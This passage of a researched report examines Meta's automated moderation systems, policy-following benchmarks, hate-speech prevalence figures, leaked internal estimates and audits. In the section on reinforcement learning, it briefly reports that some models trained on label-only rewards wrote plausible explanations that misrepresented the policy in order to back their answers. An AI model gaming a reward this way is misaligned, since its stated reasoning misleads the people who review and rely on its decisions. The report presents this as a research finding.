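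Models given only a short definition of each violation flagged far too many posts. Adding the exact scope of each rule and its exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The need for this detail is a problem for a system like FSL, which learned from a condensed version of a policy, because shortening a policy can easily remove its exceptions.

A model can score well on such a test without following the policy closely, because platforms forbid many of the same things. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore showed models the same images under different policies. A medical education policy might allow nudity that a family site's policy forbids, so the correct answer for the same image can reverse. On their main measure of how well models handle these reversals, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude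 Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. All three now have successors, but they were far more capable than any model available when Meta built FSL.

Song and colleagues then trained a small model on pairs of policies that required opposite decisions about the same image. It scored 72.1. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on, close to people's 88%, but only 69.9% on unfamiliar kinds, where people reached 90%. So training a model to follow policies in general helped, but it still applied new policies much less accurately than people did.

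Combining rules is part of the difficulty. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 2,166 cases built from 93 rules and the relationships between them. The models could often pick out the relevant evidence but failed to use it to reach a justified decision. Stating the rules explicitly or prompting the models to reason didn't reliably fix this.

### Written rules compared with past decisions

FSL accepts examples as well as a policy because past decisions can clarify what a written rule leaves unclear. Majumdar and colleagues tested examples in place of the full policy, giving each model ten typical posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the policy, but the random sample held fewer than 30 unsafe posts, too few to detect a modest difference. The examples also made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to use, because the model had to process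 them again with every post.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from examples in a test on Facebook's hate-speech policy. The test used Jev, a model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text. For each of 3,302 sentences, Jev had to name which of 41 rules the sentence broke, or answer that it broke none. With only the written rules, Jev was right 29.4% of the time. Adding the five most similar past decisions raised this to 51.6%.

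Jev did just as well, at 52.5%, when Mazzoni and Failla removed the written rules and replaced the rules' names in the past decisions with arbitrary codes. Its choice was easier in that test because it could pick only from the rules that appeared in the five decisions. Even so, the result suggests that much of Jev's success came from matching similar cases rather than interpreting the policy.

Badly chosen examples can also make a model worse. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged too many posts when the examples closely resembled the post under review. But when Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev similar examples for a version of the same Bluesky posts, its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that Mazzoni and Failla drew on both safe and unsafe posts, while Majumdar and colleagues used only posts Bluesky had already acted on, so a harmless post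 appeared beside violations that looked like it.

The researchers gave Jev only five past decisions at a time, but they picked them from more than 3,000 labelled sentences. A platform with a new rule doesn't have such a collection, and if it has only 20 examples, the best match may not be very similar to the post.

Past decisions are more promising when a platform revises an existing rule. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 and rates how serious the post is by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the rule changes, the company updates the labels in the library without changing the models.

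Lu and colleagues tested a policy revision that changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. A fine-tuned model's average precision, the share of its decisions for each label that were correct, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, while CaseLaw's fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. A model given only the written policy did worst, at about 50% before the change and 46% after. CaseLaw avoids retraining, but someone still has to decide how the new rule applies to the old cases in the library. About 8,000 of them needed new labels, if the revised posts were spread evenly.

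### How many labels a classifier still needs

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models designed to label text according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and suggests considering one for more complex risks.

Meta's researchers have since found a way to train a model with far fewer examples. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put the policy in the model's input and had the model reason about each post several times. They then used reinforcement learning to favour the attempts that earned the highest rewards. On three of Meta's own moderation tasks, this method with a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning with tens of thousands.

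On one task, the researchers needed even fewer examples. They ran a model repeatedly on 677 training posts and kept the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. RIO's data sampler also tried to pick the most useful examples, but here the researchers published the comparison.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct labels, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some models also learned to write plausible explanations that supported the right label but misrepresented the policy. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the label reduced both problems.

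The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 1, which left little room to adjust a threshold. On one task, a threshold strict enough to make 90% of flags correct caught only 5% of violations. The share rose to 59% when the model gave a first answer, checked specific points and then decided again.

Even a small training set takes work to prepare. Liu and colleagues write that policy specialists first label a few hundred examples themselves. Training expert reviewers to apply the same standard then takes about two months. Those reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months, so reducing the number of labels needed was still useful four years after Meta announced FSL.

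## Judging whether the systems worked

Facebook's public evidence that the systems worked is mainly about hate speech, where its two main measures improved while it was introducing WPIE, RIO and FSL. When Facebook announced RIO in November 2020, it said that its software had found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed, before any user reported it, up from 80.5% a year earlier and 24% in 2017. The rate reached 97% in the last quarter of 2020, according to Facebook (2021).

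The prevalence of hate speech, meaning its share of content views, also fell. In the third quarter of 2020 it was 0.10–0.11%, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) reported 0.05–0.06% for the first quarter of 2021 and 0.05% for the second. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported 0.03% for the third quarter, about 70% lower than a year earlier.

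These small percentages represent many views. According to Fortune (2020), the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that the first figure could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week. Facebook replied that people shouldn't use the figure to draw conclusions about an average user's experience. At 0.03%, the same calculation gives about three billion views a week.

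### One fall in prevalence, several systems credited

RIO came too late in the third quarter of 2020 to have much effect on that quarter's 94.7% proactive rate. Both prevalence and the proactive rate improved in the following months, as Facebook would expect if RIO worked. But Facebook first published hate speech prevalence that quarter, so outsiders have only one value from before RIO and can't tell whether prevalence was already falling. The proactive rate rose 14 points in the year before RIO and about two points in the quarter after, although by then it had little room left to rise.

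Over the next year, the company credited several systems in turn with improvements. In August 2021, its quarterly report listed RIO among the advances that had improved detection, and Schroepfer said RIO had helped reduce hate speech significantly in the first half of the year, according to TechBriefly. On 9 November, Meta said a new system covering three rules had helped reduce prevalence over the previous six months. A month later, it gave FSL some of the credit.

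The three-rule system looks for hate speech, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement, and it replaced dozens of separate models with a few larger ones. Bullying often includes threats, and incitement can include hate speech, so a model trained on all three can use examples of one violation to recognise another. If it has few examples of a violation in one language, such as bullying in Spanish, it can translate a post into a language it handles better. Meta said the system outperformed the models it replaced and took over from them in many markets within weeks, without extra hardware, but published no scores.

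More than one system may have been credited with the same improvement, because these systems can be parts of the same classifier. RIO could choose training examples for a model that uses WPIE's embeddings and covers all three rules. Meta could still have measured each part's contribution by switching it off for a random group of users, but it published no such results.

Rosen also credited some of the fall to changes in how News Feed ranked posts, including better personalisation, which could reduce views of hate speech without the software detecting any more of it. In his October 2021 post, he attributed "a significant portion" of the fall to AI, but didn't say how much.

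News events can also change prevalence. Meta blamed "real world events" when violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about a third in the first half of 2026. The first hate-speech figure came from the months before a US presidential election, which may have made it unusually high.

### The leaked estimates

In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a much less favourable account, using internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In a note from mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of the views of hate speech. He thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement. These figures appear in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean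 up the platform*, which reproduces the opening of the Journal's article.

Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reports that staff made the estimates by running the AI on a sample of posts, having human moderators check its decisions, and scaling up the result. Ars Technica describes the 0.6% as a share of views, while Fox Business describes it as a share of content. CNN (2021), citing Haugen's complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes both March estimates as shares of content. The share of views could differ widely from the share of posts if a few posts drew most of the views.

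Part of the shortfall resulted from a choice Facebook made. Insiders told the Journal that its leaders worried more about deleting too much than too little, so engineers trained models to avoid false alarms. In Facebook's own survey, users around the world ranked wrongful removals as the least of their concerns. But lowering the confidence needed to remove a post wouldn't have fixed every failure. The AI mistook mass shooters' livestreamed videos for paintball games or a trip through a car wash. Facebook estimated that it identified only 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, where it had no list of slurs in the local languages.

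The documents also give a reason to distrust the rise in the proactive rate. In 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made it harder to file them. The Journal wrote that these changes had "inflated the apparent success of the technology". If software finds 80 posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 20, the proactive rate is 80%. If the company then acts on fewer reports and removes only 10 posts that way, the rate rises to 89%, although the software still finds 80.

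Facebook had a financial reason to make these changes. According to Ars Technica, human moderation cost it $104 million in 2019, three-quarters of it for responding to user reports, and the company wanted to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15%. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said it had since removed some of the obstacles to reporting. The published figures don't show how much of the rise in the proactive rate came from handling fewer complaints.

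### How both sets of figures can be right

Rosen replied that counting removals was the wrong way to judge Facebook's work on hate speech, because it leaves out demotion and other steps, such as no longer recommending Groups and Pages that regularly post likely violations. Prevalence reflects all of these steps, and Rosen called it the most important metric.

The public and leaked figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose that users write 400 hateful posts, each of which would normally get 100 views, on a platform with 40 million views in total. The platform removes 20 of the posts, 19 of which its software found first. It demotes the other 380, which halves their views. Ignoring any views the 20 got before removal, the results are:

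| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 19 of the 20 removed posts | 95% |
| Share of hateful posts removed by software | 19 of all 400 | 4.75% |
| Prevalence with no enforcement | 40,000 of 40 million views | 0.10% |
| Prevalence after removals alone | 38,000 of 40 million views | 0.095% |
| Prevalence after removals and demotion | 19,000 of 40 million views | 0.0475% |

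Facebook's reports of a 95% proactive rate and a halving of prevalence are consistent with its engineers' reports that the software removes less than 5% of hateful posts.

The leaked estimates also limit how much of the real fall in prevalence automatic deletion can explain. Prevalence had roughly halved by the first quarter of 2021, when staff estimated that automated removals accounted for 3–5% of hate-speech views. If that estimate counts the views the removed posts would otherwise have had, automatic deletion reduced hate-speech views by no more than 5%. Most of the fall must then have come from demotion, ranking changes, human reviewers or a decline in hateful posting. WPIE and RIO could still have contributed substantially, because demotion and human review also depend on classifier scores.

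Rosen's argument is stronger on what people see than on what happens to the people who post hate speech. Fox Business reports that when Facebook demoted a post it wasn't sure enough to delete, the account that posted it went unpunished. A Facebook data scientist pointed out in 2020 that if the company missed 95% of hate speech, a group might commit 100 violations before it collected five strikes.

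### Does deletion change behaviour?

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West tested whether enforcement deters people from breaking Facebook's rules. The study covers 412 million public comments that American adults wrote on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

The researchers studied Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement, which gives each comment a score. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. If it passes a higher one, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so the researchers could compare what happened after each, much as in a randomised trial.

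Comments above the threshold aren't always deleted, because other systems can intervene, and comments below it can still be deleted if users report them. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. If crossing the threshold raised that chance by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.5 per thread, they would conclude that each deletion prevented one violation.

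In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment reduced the number that Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.95, compared with an average of about 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The effect was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the original author, so other people in the thread also changed their behaviour. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads.

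Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment roughly halved the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week. They also commented less at first. After four weeks, the reduction in rule-breaking was still statistically significant, but the drop in commenting was not. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on rule-breaking or on how much people commented.

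These results suggest that low removal rates matter even if demotion keeps prevalence down. However, hiding a comment isn't quite the same as demoting a post, and hiding might work better at a different threshold. The study counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved. It also didn't test whether the deletions were correct or compare the classifier with an older one, so it can't show whether WPIE, RIO or FSL made a difference.

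### Outside tests and an audit

Outsiders have had few chances to test Facebook's enforcement directly. In *Report and repeat*, Carlson and Rousselle (2020) studied Facebook's response to reports of hate speech. They reported more than 300 posts that appeared to break the rules, and Facebook removed only about half, according to VentureBeat.

The test shows more about how Facebook handled complaints than about its classifiers. Every post was still up when the researchers found it, so they could not count the posts that software had already removed. They may also have interpreted some rules differently from Facebook. But Facebook's proactive rate also left out any post that the company wrongly kept up after a report. The study came out in February 2020, months before RIO.

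VentureBeat also cites an NBC investigation, which found that in 2019 Instagram's automated moderation system in the United States was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of users whose activity indicated they were white. A worldwide prevalence figure can improve while such a disparity persists.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in *Can A.I. help Facebook cure its disinformation problem?* (Kahn, 2021) that AI can never fix the problem of context that lies outside the content itself. WPIE draws on some surrounding information, such as comments and user interactions, but a threat may depend on something that happened offline. Goldman also said Facebook had an interest in overstating how well its technology worked if that would deflect regulation. That is a good reason to have someone else check Facebook's figures, though it doesn't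 show that they were wrong.

VentureBeat reported the first hate-speech prevalence figure in 2020 and noted that no outsider had evaluated the metric. The accounting firm EY later examined Meta's figures for the fourth quarter of 2021. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY found that Meta had calculated them fairly and that its internal controls were working.

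EY judged the figures against criteria Meta had specified. In its opinion, published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY cautioned that other acceptable ways of measuring could give materially different results. The audit is good evidence that Meta followed its own method that quarter. It didn't cover the earlier quarters in which hate-speech prevalence fell, or test whether the classifiers caused the fall.

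### Fewer mistakes, and perhaps more misses, since 2025

Meta narrowed its automated enforcement in January 2025 because it had decided it was making too many mistakes. By August, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Prevalence stayed fairly steady in most areas, but Meta acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had led to more views of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

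Meta published its first worldwide accuracy figures that December in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It said more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. It also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted, which could still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Meta estimates accuracy by having people review a sample of the content it acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the estimate covers most but not all of its enforcement actions, and the reviewers sometimes make mistakes too.

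The new figures suggest appeals had revealed very few of the errors. VentureBeat reported that Facebook removed 22.1 million hate-speech posts in the third quarter of 2020 and restored 4,700 after appeals, or about one in 4,700. If one removal in ten was wrong then too, Facebook mistakenly removed about 2.2 million posts. The pandemic had restricted appeals, and accuracy may have been different for hate speech in 2020, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

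Accuracy has since held steady on Facebook and reached about 92% on Instagram, but these averages can obscure short failures. For example, Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

Like the proactive rate, this accuracy figure leaves out violations that Meta missed, and Meta can improve it by acting only on the clearest cases. Social Media Today reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Meta acted on less bullying and hateful content and found less of the bullying before users reported it.

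The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress from before and after Meta's changes and found that abuse had tripled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). The comparison can't separate the effect of the changes from that of a more hostile political climate, and comments to politicians aren't typical of Facebook. Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*). A current prevalence figure for hate speech would help settle the question, but Meta's summary for the first half of 2026 doesn't include one.

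### The move to large language models

Meta is replacing its older enforcement systems with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reported that in early tests its new AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026.

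Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But some employees told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and often takes down posts it should leave up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if the AI does well on common cases but poorly in languages with less data.

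A system that performs well on average can still make serious individual mistakes. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the suspension to its network security systems, so the case is evidence about Meta's automation in general rather than its harmful-content classifiers.

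In November 2021, Rosen named RIO and WPIE among the technologies the company was continuing to build. Meta's integrity updates of August and December 2025 and March 2026 don't mention RIO, WPIE or FSL. Meta said in December 2025 that the move to newer models would take several years, so some of its older classifiers were probably still running then. It hasn't said whether any of those were built with WPIE, RIO or FSL.
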